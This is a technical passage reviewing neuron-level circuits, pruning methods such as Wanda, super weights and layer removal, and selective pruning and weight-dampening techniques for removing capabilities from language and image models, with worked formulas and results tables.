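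Many researchers therefore replace neurons with the features found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to describe the model's activity with a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Arora and colleagues tested whether this is necessary for subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "are" after "the parents". In Llama 3.1 8B, keeping about 200 neurons and setting the others to their average values preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb. These neurons formed a circuit about as small as one built from autoencoder features.

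Circuits whose nodes were neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits whose nodes were entries in the feed-forward block's output. Arora and colleagues suggest that this is because the non-linear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes features more likely to line up with neurons during training. No such function acts on the output entries. Zheng and colleagues' hubs are entries in the stream to which this output is added, so an individual hub may not correspond to any meaningful feature.

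Neurons can therefore still be useful units of study despite superposition, but the successes so far are mostly in grammar and fixed phrases. Arora and colleagues' agreement test used four simple sentence patterns. Shilov and colleagues speculate that models dedicate neurons to frequent computations that need precise answers. If so, rarely used knowledge, such as how to culture a pathogen, is less likely to have neurons of its own.

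It is also unclear why no community passed for roughly 90% of the prompts. The computations on these prompts may be spread over many neurons, or the method may have missed the right groups. The method examined only the last token of each prompt and, at each level of detail, assigned each neuron to at most one community. It also started from the five most influential neurons in each layer, which made it better suited to finding concentrated mechanisms than diffuse ones.

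### How far the words carry over

Even in brain research, the choice of measure affects which regions count as hubs. *Insights into Brain Architectures from the Homological Scaffolds of Functional Connectivity Networks* used a newer measure to identify 14 hubs among 90 regions. Only five of those 14 were also hubs by degree, and only four by betweenness.

Losing hubs does far more damage than losing random nodes, in language models as in brains. The evidence is more direct in models, since Zheng and colleagues disabled the entries and tested the model, whereas the attack on brain hubs that Stam describes was a simulation. But nobody has shown that the entries connect otherwise separate modules. They might be needed throughout the model without routing information between its parts.

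The term "module" applies less well to language models. Lim and colleagues divide all brain regions into a few large modules, and many fibres connect the regions within each one. The best-tested groups in language models are tiny, number in the thousands and account for a small part of what the model does. Members of a group influence the same predictions but needn't have strong weights between them. When a method divides all the neurons into larger groups, those groups exist mainly because the method requires them, unless engineers built modules into the model during training.

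A rule to thin connections inside modules would depend on the researcher's choice of network. It would also fail to isolate the ability to be unlearned, because an ability such as programming probably draws on many small communities, along with neurons that serve other abilities. To find the neurons that programming needs but other abilities don't, an engineer has to remove neurons both singly and in groups, and measure the effect on code and on other text.

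## What happens when a trained network's largest weights are shrunk or deleted

An engineer who wanted to copy the brain's pattern would first have to decide what counts as a thick connection in a trained network. The simplest choice is a weight that is far from zero, whatever its sign, because it scales a signal strongly. Several rules would then fit the brain data or the popular description of it, and they treat the same three weights differently:

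| Rule | 0.2 becomes | −0.5 becomes | 1.0 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrink every weight by a fifth | 0.16 | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| Shrink any weight larger than 0.8 to 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.8 |
| Delete any weight larger than 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0 |

Shrinking every weight matches an even loss of streamlines, which may be most of what the scans show. Shrinking only the largest weights, known as clipping, matches a loss concentrated in thick connections. The thick connections in the scans thinned and survived, so deleting the largest weights matches the literal wording of "loss of the most-used connections" but not the scans.

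A brain connection is a bundle of many fibres, so its closest equivalent in a trained network might be all the weights between two groups of neurons. Thinning the bundle would then mean deleting some of those weights, which is close to what engineers do when they prune a network.

### Shrinking every weight

Transformers repeatedly normalise the vectors inside them, which means rescaling each vector to a standard size. A common version divides every entry by the root mean square of all the entries:

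norm(y) = y / √mean(y²)

Suppose a layer computes y = Wx and normalisation comes directly after it. If every weight in W shrinks by a fifth, every entry of y does too, and so does the root mean square:

norm(0.8·Wx) = 0.8·Wx / (0.8·√mean((Wx)²)) = norm(Wx)

For example, an output of (3, 4) has a root mean square of 3.54 and normalises to (0.85, 1.13). The shrunken output, (2.4, 3.2), has a root mean square of 2.83 and normalises to the same values. In practice the match is not quite exact, because models add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. The match also requires any fixed offset in the layer to shrink with the weights.

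A change that leaves every output the same can't remove a capability.

Most transformer layers add their output to the residual stream before the next normalisation, so shrinking one layer's weights weakens that layer relative to the others. But in models that normalise the stream each time a layer reads it, normalisation cancels any uniform shrinkage of the whole stream. For example, shrinking the starting token vectors and all the matrices that write to the stream by a fifth shrinks the whole stream by a fifth and leaves the model's predictions unchanged.

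An attention head scores relevance by multiplying two vectors, a query and a key, each produced by its own weight matrix. Shrinking every matrix in the model by 20% therefore reduces the scores to 64% (0.8 × 0.8) of their former values, unless the model also normalises queries and keys. Each head then spreads its attention more evenly. This affects everything the model does, and there is no reason to expect it to weaken one ability and spare the rest.

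### What ordinary pruning deletes

Engineers have several ways to estimate which weights matter least. One is magnitude pruning, which deletes the weights closest to zero. It takes little compute, but it ignores how much input a weight receives and whether later layers depend on the result.

Optimal Brain Damage, a method from 1989, estimates how much the loss (the error that training minimises) would rise. For a small change δ in one weight,

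change in loss ≈ g·δ + ½·h·δ²

where g is the slope of the loss and h is its curvature, both with respect to that weight. Training should have brought the slope close to zero, and deleting the weight means δ = −w, so the estimated cost is ½·h·w². The estimate treats each weight separately and works best for small changes.

Calculating curvature for billions of weights is expensive. Wanda, the method in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, needs only the weights and a sample of text. Its score is

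|w| · ‖x‖

where ‖x‖ is the square root of the summed squares of the weight's input over the sample. Ilin and Richtárik (2026), in *QK-Wanda*, show what this measures. Deleting one weight changes its neuron's output by −w·x on each token, so the squared changes add up to w²‖x‖², the square of Wanda's score. That is the exact cost to the layer's output of deleting one weight. The costs of deleting many weights don't simply add up, because their effects can reinforce or cancel one another.

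Suppose three weights lead into the same neuron. Each of the last three columns gives one method's scores, and that method would delete the weight with the lowest score.

| Weight | Input strength | Curvature h | Magnitude | Wanda | Optimal Brain Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 0.2 | 10 | 40 | **0.2** | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| B = −0.5 | 1 | 8 | 0.5 | **0.5** | 1.0 |
| C = 1.0 | 3 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 3.0 | **0.2** |

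Magnitude pruning deletes A because it is small, although its input is strong. Wanda deletes B because its input is weak. Optimal Brain Damage gives B the highest score because B's input is active mainly when the loss is sensitive to this neuron. C's input is stronger than B's, but mostly when the neuron's output makes little difference to the loss. Optimal Brain Damage would therefore delete C, the largest weight, first, while magnitude pruning and Wanda would delete it last.

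Preserving a layer's output doesn't guarantee that the whole model works equally well. Ilin and Richtárik adapted Wanda to account for how queries and keys interact. They pruned 80% of the query and key weights in 15 models, which left most of each model intact because queries and keys hold only 4% to 16% of its weights. Their method reduced the error in the products of queries and keys by an average of 45% compared with Wanda, but Llama-3.1-70B had substantially higher perplexity than it did under Wanda. Perplexity measures a model's uncertainty about the next token, and a perplexity of 6 is like choosing evenly among six tokens.

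### How much pruning can remove

According to *LLMs can Compress LLMs* (2026), an earlier method, SparseGPT, deleted 50% to 60% of the weights in models with about 175 billion parameters, with a minimal increase in perplexity. SparseGPT adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the deleted ones, whereas Wanda, another pruning method, leaves them unchanged.

Newer methods mostly make small improvements on Wanda. *F-WANDA* (2026) adds information about how sensitive the loss is, which requires one extra backward pass through the model. With half their weights deleted, Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B scored 1.6 and 1.4 percentage points higher on the MMLU knowledge test when pruned with F-WANDA than with Wanda. Each figure comes from a single run, so these small differences are tentative.

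Light pruning may not hurt a model. In *Revisiting the Effectiveness of LLM Pruning for Test-Time Scaling* (2026), another language model graded a model's written reasoning on competition mathematics. The model scored 2.63 after Wanda deleted 20% of its weights, compared with 2.50 before pruning. With a longer limit on the reasoning, it scored 2.30 after pruning and 2.23 before. These differences are too small to show that pruning improves reasoning, but they show no sign of damage.

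A pruned model that still works may be no better than a small model trained from scratch. *Small LLMs* (2026) compared the two. The pruned models were trained on 200 billion tokens, lost half their weights, and were then trained on another 50 billion. They beat small models trained on 50 billion tokens. When the small models were instead trained on 250 billion tokens, the same total, only the models pruned by deleting individual weights still did better. Models pruned by removing larger units, such as whole layers, did no better than the small models.

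These results show that many weights can be deleted together without loss, but deleting weights that no capability needs can't remove an unwanted capability.

### Deleting the largest weights

Researchers knew before the current generation of models that deleting a few extreme weights could greatly harm a network's performance. *BERT Busters* (2021) reports that zeroing 24 normalisation weights in RoBERTa, an early transformer, raised its loss almost fourfold. The 24 weights were the scale and offset for one entry of the normalised vector in each of 12 layers.

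In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that deleting a single weight from Llama-7B made the model produce gibberish. They called it a "super weight" and compared deleting it with deleting 7,000 other very large weights, some of them larger than the super weight.

| Change to Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tests | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 5.7 |
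| Delete 7,000 other large weights | 69.2% | 6.1 |
| Delete the super weight | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| Delete the super weight but restore the activation it creates | 50.1% | 721 |

Size therefore doesn't explain the super weight's importance. The weight is in W_out, the second matrix of an early feed-forward block, and it multiplies the output of a neuron that is already unusually active. This produces an enormous value in one entry of the residual stream, and the value persists through the rest of the model. Deleting the super weight reduced this value by 75%.

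When Yu and colleagues deleted the super weight but restored the enormous value it normally produces, the model recovered only about two-fifths of the accuracy it had lost, so the weight must have other effects too. One is to make common words and punctuation less likely. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with 81.4% probability. Without the super weight, its top prediction was "the", at 9.0%.

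Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, confirmed the collapse in five models, using the locations that Yu and colleagues had published. Zeroing two weights in OLMo-1B raised its perplexity from 13 to nearly 48,000. In five other models, Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the two largest weights instead, with no measurable effect. The largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B were larger than those in OLMo-1B, but deleting them was harmless.

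Subramanian and colleagues conclude that this kind of collapse doesn't occur in every language model. Their experiment doesn't establish that, because they zeroed the largest weights, and Yu and colleagues find super weights by spikes in activity, not by size. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence against the conclusion. Qin and colleagues added noise to a model's input, ranked its neurons by how much their activity changed, and zeroed them in that order until perplexity rose at least tenfold. This took only four neurons in the chat versions of Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, whereas Subramanian and colleagues had found no effect from zeroing the largest weights in the basic versions of both.

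Qin and colleagues tested 21 models with up to 72 billion weights and found that zeroing fewer than ten neurons was often enough to make a model collapse. Most of these "neurons" are numbers that W_out writes into the residual stream. The collapse tends to be sudden. When one 70-billion-weight model was asked for the capital of France, its probability of answering "Paris" was 74% with one neuron zeroed, 46% with two and 0.0005% with three.

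Models differ in where they are this fragile. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that removing one entry of the internal vector made LLaDA-8B, which unlike most language models generates text by diffusion, repeat itself endlessly. Removing the corresponding entry from Llama-3.1-8B caused only a minor drop in accuracy.

Mixture-of-experts models, which run only a few of their sub-networks ("experts") for each token, may also depend less on single weights. In *Language models are getting harder to kill*, Wesel (2025) searched several of these models for super weights. Zeroing the candidates stopped only Qwen3-MoE from writing coherently. Wesel suggests that training usually spreads work across the experts, so no single weight affects every token. The search was small and might have missed super weights elsewhere. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large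 Language Models* describes a very small number of pivotal experts, so these models can still have weak points.

Deleting a super weight is useless for unlearning because it damages the model broadly. In Llama-7B, it lowered accuracy on all seven tests, much as disabling hubs did in other models. The damage may also take little training to repair. *Superweight Surgery*, a forum post, describes deleting the super weight from OLMo-1B and then training a small patch to one row of a matrix. The patch recovered about 93% of the lost performance through a different mechanism from the original weight's.

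### Shrinking only the largest

Clipping is closer to the brain's pattern than deletion, but the evidence on it is less direct. Yu and colleagues used it as part of quantisation, which saves memory by storing each weight less precisely. A few extreme values make this harder because they widen the range the stored numbers must cover. The team clipped the largest weights, rounded all the weights, and then restored the super weight. This preserved accuracy better than ordinary rounding when large blocks of weights shared one scale.

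A network can apparently tolerate some shrinking of most large weights, provided the super weight isn't shrunk too. But rounding also changed the weights, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of clipping. Yu and colleagues also multiplied super weights by factors from 0 to 3 and found that making them somewhat larger improved accuracy very slightly.

A training experiment by Subramanian and colleagues suggests that even moderate weight changes can be harmful. They trained between 100 and 8,192 selected weights in OLMo-1B on science questions and froze the rest. The selected weights changed by only about 8% on average, but accuracy fell from 61% to about 25%, the level of guessing. When they instead trained 4,096 random weights from the same type of matrix, accuracy rose to 64%.

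The paper describes the weights it chose as the largest in one place and as the published super weights in another. Yu and colleagues list only two super weights for this model, so nearly all of the weights must have been chosen for their size. Training can increase a weight as well as reduce it. The result shows that changing only large weights can ruin a model, but it doesn't show whether shrinking them all slightly would.

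### Layers that a model can lose

A model may still work after losing an entire layer, even if losing a single weight can ruin it. If an engineer removes a layer, the residual stream passes to the next one without the removed layer's addition. Block Influence, one method for choosing which layers to remove, picks those whose output points in nearly the same direction as their input, since they change the stream least.

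Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed a quarter of the layers from several models and then retrained them briefly on answers written by the original models. Llama-3.1-8B kept nearly 90% of its original performance on tests where it chose among fixed answers, but 63.4% on tasks where it had to write an answer, such as solving a maths problem or writing code.

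More targeted retraining restored only part of the lost accuracy. Llama's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, fell from 79.3% to 0.9% after pruning. Retraining all the remaining weights on similar maths problems raised it to only 51.5%. Shrestha and colleagues used modest amounts of data and computing power, but they also tested a publicly available model that had lost half its layers and then been trained on about 94 billion tokens. It too remained weak at maths and code.

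A layer can look redundant because the test is too easy. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) found that early layers matter most for retrieving facts and for assigning probabilities to text, while middle and late layers are essential for reasoning and for writing answers. Redundant layers are also in different places in different models, according to *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression* (2026).

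Shrestha and colleagues also removed one layer at a time. Removing some early layers in Qwen or some late ones in Llama made almost no difference. Removing others caused sharp drops in maths or coding but had little effect on summarising news articles. To find out why, they gave Llama 200 short sums such as (7 + 5) − 6 and checked only the first token of each answer. Accuracy fell substantially when they removed layers near the middle, so the model had become worse at arithmetic itself, as well as at writing out long solutions. In Qwen, removing layer 23 produced many more unmatched brackets in code.

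These losses were somewhat selective, but nobody had set out to cause them. A layer is also a very large part of a model, and removing one may impair abilities that none of the tests measured.

### Pruning rules copied from development

Some researchers have designed pruning rules to imitate the developing brain. Han, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Developmental Plasticity-inspired Adaptive Pruning for Deep Spiking and Artificial Neural Networks*, based theirs on the principle "use it or lose it, gradually decay". They score each connection by the activity of the neurons at its two ends:

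importance = S_pre · S_post · (S_post − θ)

S_pre is the sending neuron's activity, S_post is the receiving neuron's activity, and θ is the receiving neuron's average activity so far. A connection gains importance if the sender is active when the receiver's activity is above θ. Each connection also has a survival score, which rises or falls after every pass through the training data. The method deletes a connection only when this score drops below zero, so a single period of low activity isn't enough to remove it. This imitates how synapses shrink before they disappear.

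Han and colleagues tested the rule on networks that recognise images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, a standard network's accuracy rose by 0.23 percentage points after the rule deleted 41.5% of its weights, a gain small enough to be chance. On the much larger ImageNet, a network's accuracy fell by one point when 59.6% of its weights were deleted. The accuracy of a spiking network, whose neurons communicate in pulses as biological neurons do, fell by 5.3 points on ImageNet when the rule deleted about half its weights.

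The rule imitates activity-dependent synapse loss reasonably well, but it does the opposite of removing the most-used connections. It also differs from removing an ability from a finished model because it prunes while the network is still learning, so the network can adapt as it shrinks.

In *Concurrence of form and function in developing networks*, Millán, Torres and colleagues (2019) simulated a simpler network that stores patterns and recalls them from noisy versions. Neurons gained and lost connections at rates that depended on their incoming signals. When busy neurons gained connections readily enough, some became hubs, which helped the network recall patterns despite noise. Good recall also kept the hubs active. At high noise levels, networks that started with evenly spread connections never developed hubs and couldn't recall anything.

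### Using noise to find spare connections

Moore and Chaudhuri (2020), in *Using noise to probe recurrent neural network structure and prune synapses*, proposed a rule that looks for detours. They called it noise-prune and designed it for recurrent networks, in which neurons feed signals back to one another. If two neurons fluctuate together more than their direct connection would explain, signals are probably also travelling between them by other routes, and the direct connection is probably redundant. The rule adds random noise to the network and keeps each positive connection with probability

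p = K · w · Var(x_i − x_j)

where Var(x_i − x_j) is the variance of the difference between the two neurons' activity. The constant K sets how many connections survive overall. For negative connections, the rule uses the size of the weight and the variance of the sum. It then divides each surviving weight by p, which makes it stronger.

Two connections might each have a weight of 1, with K at 0.5 and every neuron's variance at 1. If the neurons joined by the first have a covariance of 0.9, the variance of their difference is 1 + 1 − 1.8 = 0.2, so the connection has a 10% chance of surviving and becomes ten times stronger if it does. If the neurons joined by the second have a covariance of 0.1, that connection has a 90% chance of surviving and becomes only 1.1 times stronger if it does. Each weight still averages 1 over many runs.

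Moore and Chaudhuri proved that this approximately preserves how a network's activity evolves over time, but only for networks in which connections are equally strong in both directions and each neuron's activity leaks away quickly. The average number of connections needed is about 4N·log(N)/ε², where N is the number of neurons and ε is the permitted error. With an error of 50%, that is 22% of the possible connections among 1,000 neurons and 3% among 10,000. With an error of 10%, the formula gives more connections than 1,000 neurons can have, so the proof is useful mainly for very large networks.

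One example of noise-prune's results comes close to the brain's pattern. In a network with three dense clusters and a few links between them, noise-prune kept most of the links between clusters and removed most connections within clusters. But it also kept the few exceptionally strong connections within clusters, and it strengthened the connections that remained. The match with the scans is better if a thick brain connection consists of many weak links between neurons with similar activity, because noise-prune would delete many of those links and make the connection thinner.

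Senthil and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Effective pruning of task-trained recurrent neural networks using noisy fluctuations*, tested the rule on networks the proof doesn't cover. They trained 24 networks of 512 neurons on eight tasks that involved skills such as remembering a stimulus or producing a sequence. They then removed between 10% and 80% of the connections without retraining the networks. The table shows the share of the original performance that remained, averaged over these pruning levels.

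| Pruning method | Performance kept |
|---|---|
| Noise-prune, with strengthening capped at 3.7 times | 89% |
| Noise-prune | 86% |
| Magnitude, with noise-prune's random selection and strengthening | 86% |
| A version of Optimal Brain Surgeon, which adjusts the surviving weights | 80% |
| Noise-prune's scores alone | 75% |
| Magnitude | 69% |
| Magnitude, with all survivors strengthened equally to restore the total | 35% |
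| Random | 9% |

Strengthening the surviving connections mattered about as much as choosing them well. Each connection needed its own adjustment, because strengthening them all by the same factor made magnitude pruning much worse. These networks have no normalisation to cancel a uniform change. Very large increases also did harm, so the cap helped. Compensation can help language models too; *Efficient Post-Training Pruning of Large Language Models with Statistical Correction* (2026) found that a light correction after pruning half the weights consistently reduced perplexity without any retraining.

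The strengthening has a clear biological parallel, because the inputs that survive in the developing thalamus become much stronger, but the selection rule has no such clear parallel. Inputs to the thalamus are at risk when they are silent beside active neighbours, whereas noise-prune removes connections between neurons whose activity matches. Senthil and Chaudhuri describe this part of the rule as a possible analogy, not an established mechanism.

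None of these experiments directly tests the brain's pruning pattern. Such a test would divide a trained network into modules and compare the effects of removing the same total weight from strong connections within modules, from strong connections between modules, and at random. It would measure several abilities separately after each removal. Senthil and Chaudhuri trained each network on only one task, so their results can't show whether a pruning rule would remove one ability and spare another.

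## Removing a capability by selective pruning

To remove a capability, an engineer prunes not the parts a model doesn't need, as when saving memory, but those that matter a lot on the forget set and little on the retain set. Since 2023 researchers have looked for such parts among neurons, single weights and attention heads. With every method the model also loses some wanted ability, and the amount varies widely.

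### Scoring each neuron by a ratio

Pochinkov and Schoots proposed the simplest of these methods, selective pruning. They run text from both datasets through the model and record how active each neuron is. Most neurons are at or near zero on most text, so they treat a neuron's average distance from zero as its importance. The score compares the two datasets:

score = average |activation| on forget data / (average |activation| on retain data + ε)

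The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. They delete the 2% of feed-forward neurons with the highest scores, run both datasets through the pruned model, recalculate every score and delete the next 2%. They continued for 50 steps, until no feed-forward neurons remained, to see how performance declined from start to finish. In practice, an engineer would stop once performance on the retain set had fallen to the lowest acceptable level.

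Suppose code is the forget set and general text is the retain set:

| Neuron | Activity on code | Activity on general text | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code specialist | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 |
| Hub, busy on everything | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Nearly silent neuron | 0.009 | 0.001 | 9 |

Pruning by the ratio removes the specialist and keeps the hub. A rule that removed the most active neuron would delete the hub first, because the hub is the most active even on code.

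The ratio ignores scale, so the nearly silent neuron in the last row scores as high as the specialist, although deleting it would change almost nothing. Activity is also only a proxy for importance.

### How much general ability it costs

In OPT-6.7B, a language model from Meta, Pochinkov and Schoots could cut accuracy at predicting code by about 35% while losing 5% of accuracy on general text. Cutting code accuracy by 80% reduced general accuracy by about 20%. Pruning therefore became less selective as it continued, removing seven points of code accuracy for each point of general accuracy at first, but only three between the 35% and 80% cuts. Neurons used mostly for code are removed early, and later batches contain more neurons that are also used for general text.

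Perplexity followed a similar pattern, doubling on general text by the time it had risen 64-fold on code. The pruning is clearly selective, but few developers would release a model that had lost a fifth of its accuracy on ordinary text.

The harm to other capabilities also depends on what the engineer wants to separate. Pruning separated Python from other programming languages less well than it separated code from general text. In image models, it separated bird recognition well from recognition of other things. Knowledge of how to culture a pathogen overlaps heavily with ordinary biology, so separating the two would probably be more like separating Python from other languages than separating out bird recognition.

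Pruning mostly separated coding ability from general text ability better in models trained with dropout. Dropout switches off a random selection of neurons at each training step, so that the network can't rely too heavily on any one of them. Pochinkov and Schoots had expected dropout to spread each ability over more neurons and make it harder to remove. The table gives the widest gap, in percentage points, that pruning opened between the drop in accuracy on code and the drop on general text.

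| Model | Dropout | Pruning feed-forward neurons | Pruning attention neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | yes | 59.6 | 28.4 |
| RoBERTa-355M | yes | 58.3 | 41.5 |
| Galactica-1.3B | yes | 52.4 | 41.7 |
| Pythia-1.4B | no | 46.2 | 46.6 |

Pythia is the only one of the four models trained without dropout, and it separated best when the researchers pruned attention neurons. Dropout may not be the cause, because the models also differ in design and training data. Training the same model with and without dropout would be a proper test.

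In OPT-1.3B, deleting neurons in one step worked very slightly better at first than deleting the same number over several steps and remeasuring after each. Remeasuring helped only late in the process, when one-step pruning sometimes made the model better at code again.

### Toxic comments and critical neurons

The same method can target a tendency as well as a skill. Pochinkov and Schoots used toxic online comments as the forget set and civil ones as the retain set. They then deleted 0.5% of the feed-forward neurons and 0.5% of the attention neurons in Llama-2-7B in a single step.

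| Llama-2-7B | Toxic comments generated | Perplexity | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 1.5% | 7.90 | 33.6% |
| After pruning | 0.0% | 7.94 | 33.0% |

Pruning did very little damage to the model's performance, but there was also little toxicity to remove. The model produced about 15 toxic comments in 1,000, and only after the researchers changed the opening words because their usual prompt hardly ever produced any.

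After two such steps, MMLU accuracy fell to zero and perplexity rose above 100,000. Pochinkov and Schoots attribute the collapse to a few "critical neurons" in the feed-forward layers, and suspect that these neurons have very large activations that normalisation depends on. This explanation fits the collapses caused by deleting a super weight.

The ratio doesn't prevent this, because a neuron can be both critical and somewhat specialised. A neuron with an average activity of 30 on toxic comments and 10 on civil ones scores 3, the same as one with 0.3 and 0.1, but deleting the first removes a far larger signal. An engineer could guard against this by keeping any neuron whose removal noticeably harms performance on the retain set, whatever its score.

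### Shrinking weights instead of deleting neurons

Selective Synaptic Dampening, or SSD, looks much more like the thinning in the brain scans. Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, developed it for image classifiers, mainly with privacy in mind. It works on individual weights and measures importance by the squared slope of the model's log-probability:

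F_i(D) = average over D of (∂ log p / ∂θ_i)²

Here θ_i is one weight and p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. F_i is large if a small change in the weight would noticeably change that probability. It is an estimate of the curvature used in Optimal Brain Damage, and it takes little compute to calculate.

The crudest way to use this measure would be to zero every weight with any importance for the forget set. Foster and colleagues reject that because most weights have at least a little importance for almost any data, so the whole model would fail. *FiCABU* (2025), which adapts SSD to small devices, makes the same objection and adds that zeroing gives up any graded control. SSD changes a weight only if it matters much more to the forget set than to the training data as a whole:

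if F_i(forget) > α·F_i(all), then θ_i becomes β·θ_i, where β = min(λ·F_i(all)/F_i(forget), 1)

The setting α determines how specialised a weight must be before SSD shrinks it, and a higher λ makes SSD shrink the weight less. With α at 10 and λ at 1, SSD doesn't change a weight that is five times as important to the forget set as to all the data. A weight 20 times as important keeps 5% of its value, and one 100 times as important keeps 1%.

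Foster and colleagues used these settings for most of their tests, and *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) still uses them when it includes SSD as a baseline. SSD shrinks weights instead of deleting them, but in practice the result is close to deletion. With these settings, it changes only weights whose ratio exceeds 10, so each one loses at least 90% of its value. In a test on faces, with α at 50 and λ at 0.1, the loss was at least 99.8%.

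Foster and colleagues compared it with other methods on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They tuned the settings on another class, rockets, so mushrooms are the fairer test. The last column gives the share of mushroom photographs that an attacker's classifier labelled as training data.

| Method (ResNet18 network) | Accuracy on the other 99 classes | Accuracy on mushrooms | Attack |
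|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 76.3% | 80.1% | 95.2% |
| Retraining from scratch without mushrooms | 72.9% | 0% | 0.2% |
| Further training on the other classes | 64.0% | 0% | 13.0% |
| Bad Teacher (imitating an incompetent model) | 74.5% | 0% | 0.0% |
| UNSIR (noise, then repair) | 73.8% | 27.3% | 1.5% |
| Amnesiac (training on random wrong labels) | 73.6% | 0% | 46.5% |
| SSD | 75.6% | 0% | 0.2% |

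SSD matched the retrained network on mushrooms and under attack, and lost less than a point of accuracy on the other classes. It changed only 1.7% of the weights when the target was rockets. An older method, Fisher Forgetting, uses the same importance measure to add noise throughout the network, and it reduced accuracy on the other classes to 1.2%. Changing only a few weights therefore seems essential.

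It is less clear that shrinking weights works better than deleting neurons. Pochinkov and Schoots used both methods to remove a vision transformer's ability to recognise mushrooms. Its accuracy on the other classes fell from 89.8% to 89.5% with selective pruning and to 88.6% with SSD, but the pruned model still recognised 3% of mushrooms, while the SSD model recognised none. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of shrinking, because the methods also differ in whether they act on neurons or on weights. Such comparisons also depend on tuning. UNSIR left the transformer with 84% accuracy on mushrooms in Foster and colleagues' test and 0% in Pochinkov and Schoots's.

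SSD does not guarantee that it has removed anything in particular, and using it repeatedly eventually degrades the model. Foster and colleagues also note that unlearning experiments rarely involve forgetting more than 5% to 10% of the data. A class of photographs is a smaller and better-labelled target than the ability to program.

Loss-free SSD, a later variant, compares weights more locally by dividing each weight's ratio by the largest ratio in its layer, as *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) explains. How a weight is treated therefore depends partly on its neighbours, as a synapse's survival does in a developing brain, though a layer is a much larger group than the inputs to one cell.

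### Leaving the weights alone

Some neurons serve both the unwanted skill and a wanted one, and deleting them harms both. For example, one neuron in Gemma-2B responds to both programming keywords and numbers. Li, Sun and Weng (2025), in *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, therefore change these neurons' behavior only when the model seems to be using the unwanted skill.

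Their first method, Neuron Adjust, records the mean and spread of each neuron's input on the forget and retain sets. While the model runs, it checks whether each new value v looks more like forget data. If so, it usually replaces the value with

v′ = μ_r − σ_r·(v − μ_f)/σ_f

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation on the forget set (f) or the retain set (r). If a neuron averages 3 on code and 0 on maths, with a standard deviation of 1 on both, a value of 4 becomes −1. The new value is as far from the maths average as the old one was from the code average, but in the opposite direction, which acts as a penalty. Li and colleagues adjust only the neurons whose averages differ most, up to 3% of all neurons in the tests on maths and code and 5% in the tests on languages.

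Key Space Detection uses the activity of all the neurons in a layer together. The researchers draw a box around the activity that questions from the forget set produce. In the last layer of Llama-3-8B, a box extending between 15 and 20 standard deviations on each side of the average contained the activity from every maths question they tried and from no coding question. When a new prompt produces activity inside the box, the software stops the model and prints "Your query is not valid."

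The targets were school maths, Python programming and seven human languages. For most of them, Key Space Detection reduced performance on the target by more than 80%, while performance on other skills and on MMLU fell by less than 10%. Neuron Adjust was less precise. It could remove English, Spanish or Hindi without much other damage, but removing German, Chinese, Vietnamese or Arabic also harmed at least one other language. Li and colleagues ran each experiment three times and reported the best result, so typical results are probably somewhat worse.

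Both methods leave the skill in the weights. Key Space Detection is a filter, and anyone with a copy of the model can switch it off. It suits a company that only wants its own chatbot to stop answering certain questions, but it isn't unlearning by Lee and colleagues' definition.

Li and colleagues also tested selective pruning. It removed maths while keeping code, but when they tried to remove code and keep maths, the models produced nonsense after losing just 0.01% of their neurons. In Llama-3-8B that would be fewer than 50. Li and colleagues attribute the failure to neurons that maths and code share, but the loss of a few critical neurons seems at least as likely, given that the models failed after so little pruning. The narrow retain set may also have contributed, because it consisted of school maths problems and could protect only the neurons those problems use, whereas Pochinkov and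 Schoots had used general text.

### Low-rank edits

A capability may not line up with any set of neurons, particularly if the model stores features in superposition. Fu, Duan and Cai (2026), in *SCALPEL*, avoid choosing neurons at all. They freeze the original weights W and train a small correction to each weight matrix in the attention and feed-forward layers:

W′ = W + s·B·A

The correction to the weights is sBA, where B is a tall matrix with two columns, A is a wide matrix with two rows, and s is a fixed scale. For a 2,000 by 2,000 weight matrix, this means training 8,000 numbers instead of four million. The correction can change every weight slightly, but it depends on only two directions in the layer's input, which needn't match individual neurons.

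The training data consists of prompts with a right and a wrong answer, such as "What do bees make?" with "honey" and "milk". Training reduces the gap between their log-probabilities:

gap = log p(right) − log p(wrong)

A penalty also discourages the correction from affecting general text, and two further penalties keep the correction small and concentrated. The first penalty serves the same purpose as the retain data in selective pruning.

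Fu and colleagues tried to remove 24 capabilities from Llama-3.2-1B, one at a time. Before any edit, the model's perplexity on general text was 11.1 and its average score across all the tasks was 0.497.

| Capability to remove | Accuracy on it | Perplexity afterwards | Average score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical computation | 100% → 0% | 11.1 | 0.516 |
| Moral reasoning | 94.4% → 19.4% | 11.2 | 0.480 |
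| Logical reasoning | 93.9% → 51.5% | 11.3 | 0.460 |
| Common sense | 94.9% → 56.4% | 12.4 | 0.379 |
| Spatial reasoning | 72.5% → 75.0% | 11.0 | 0.519 |
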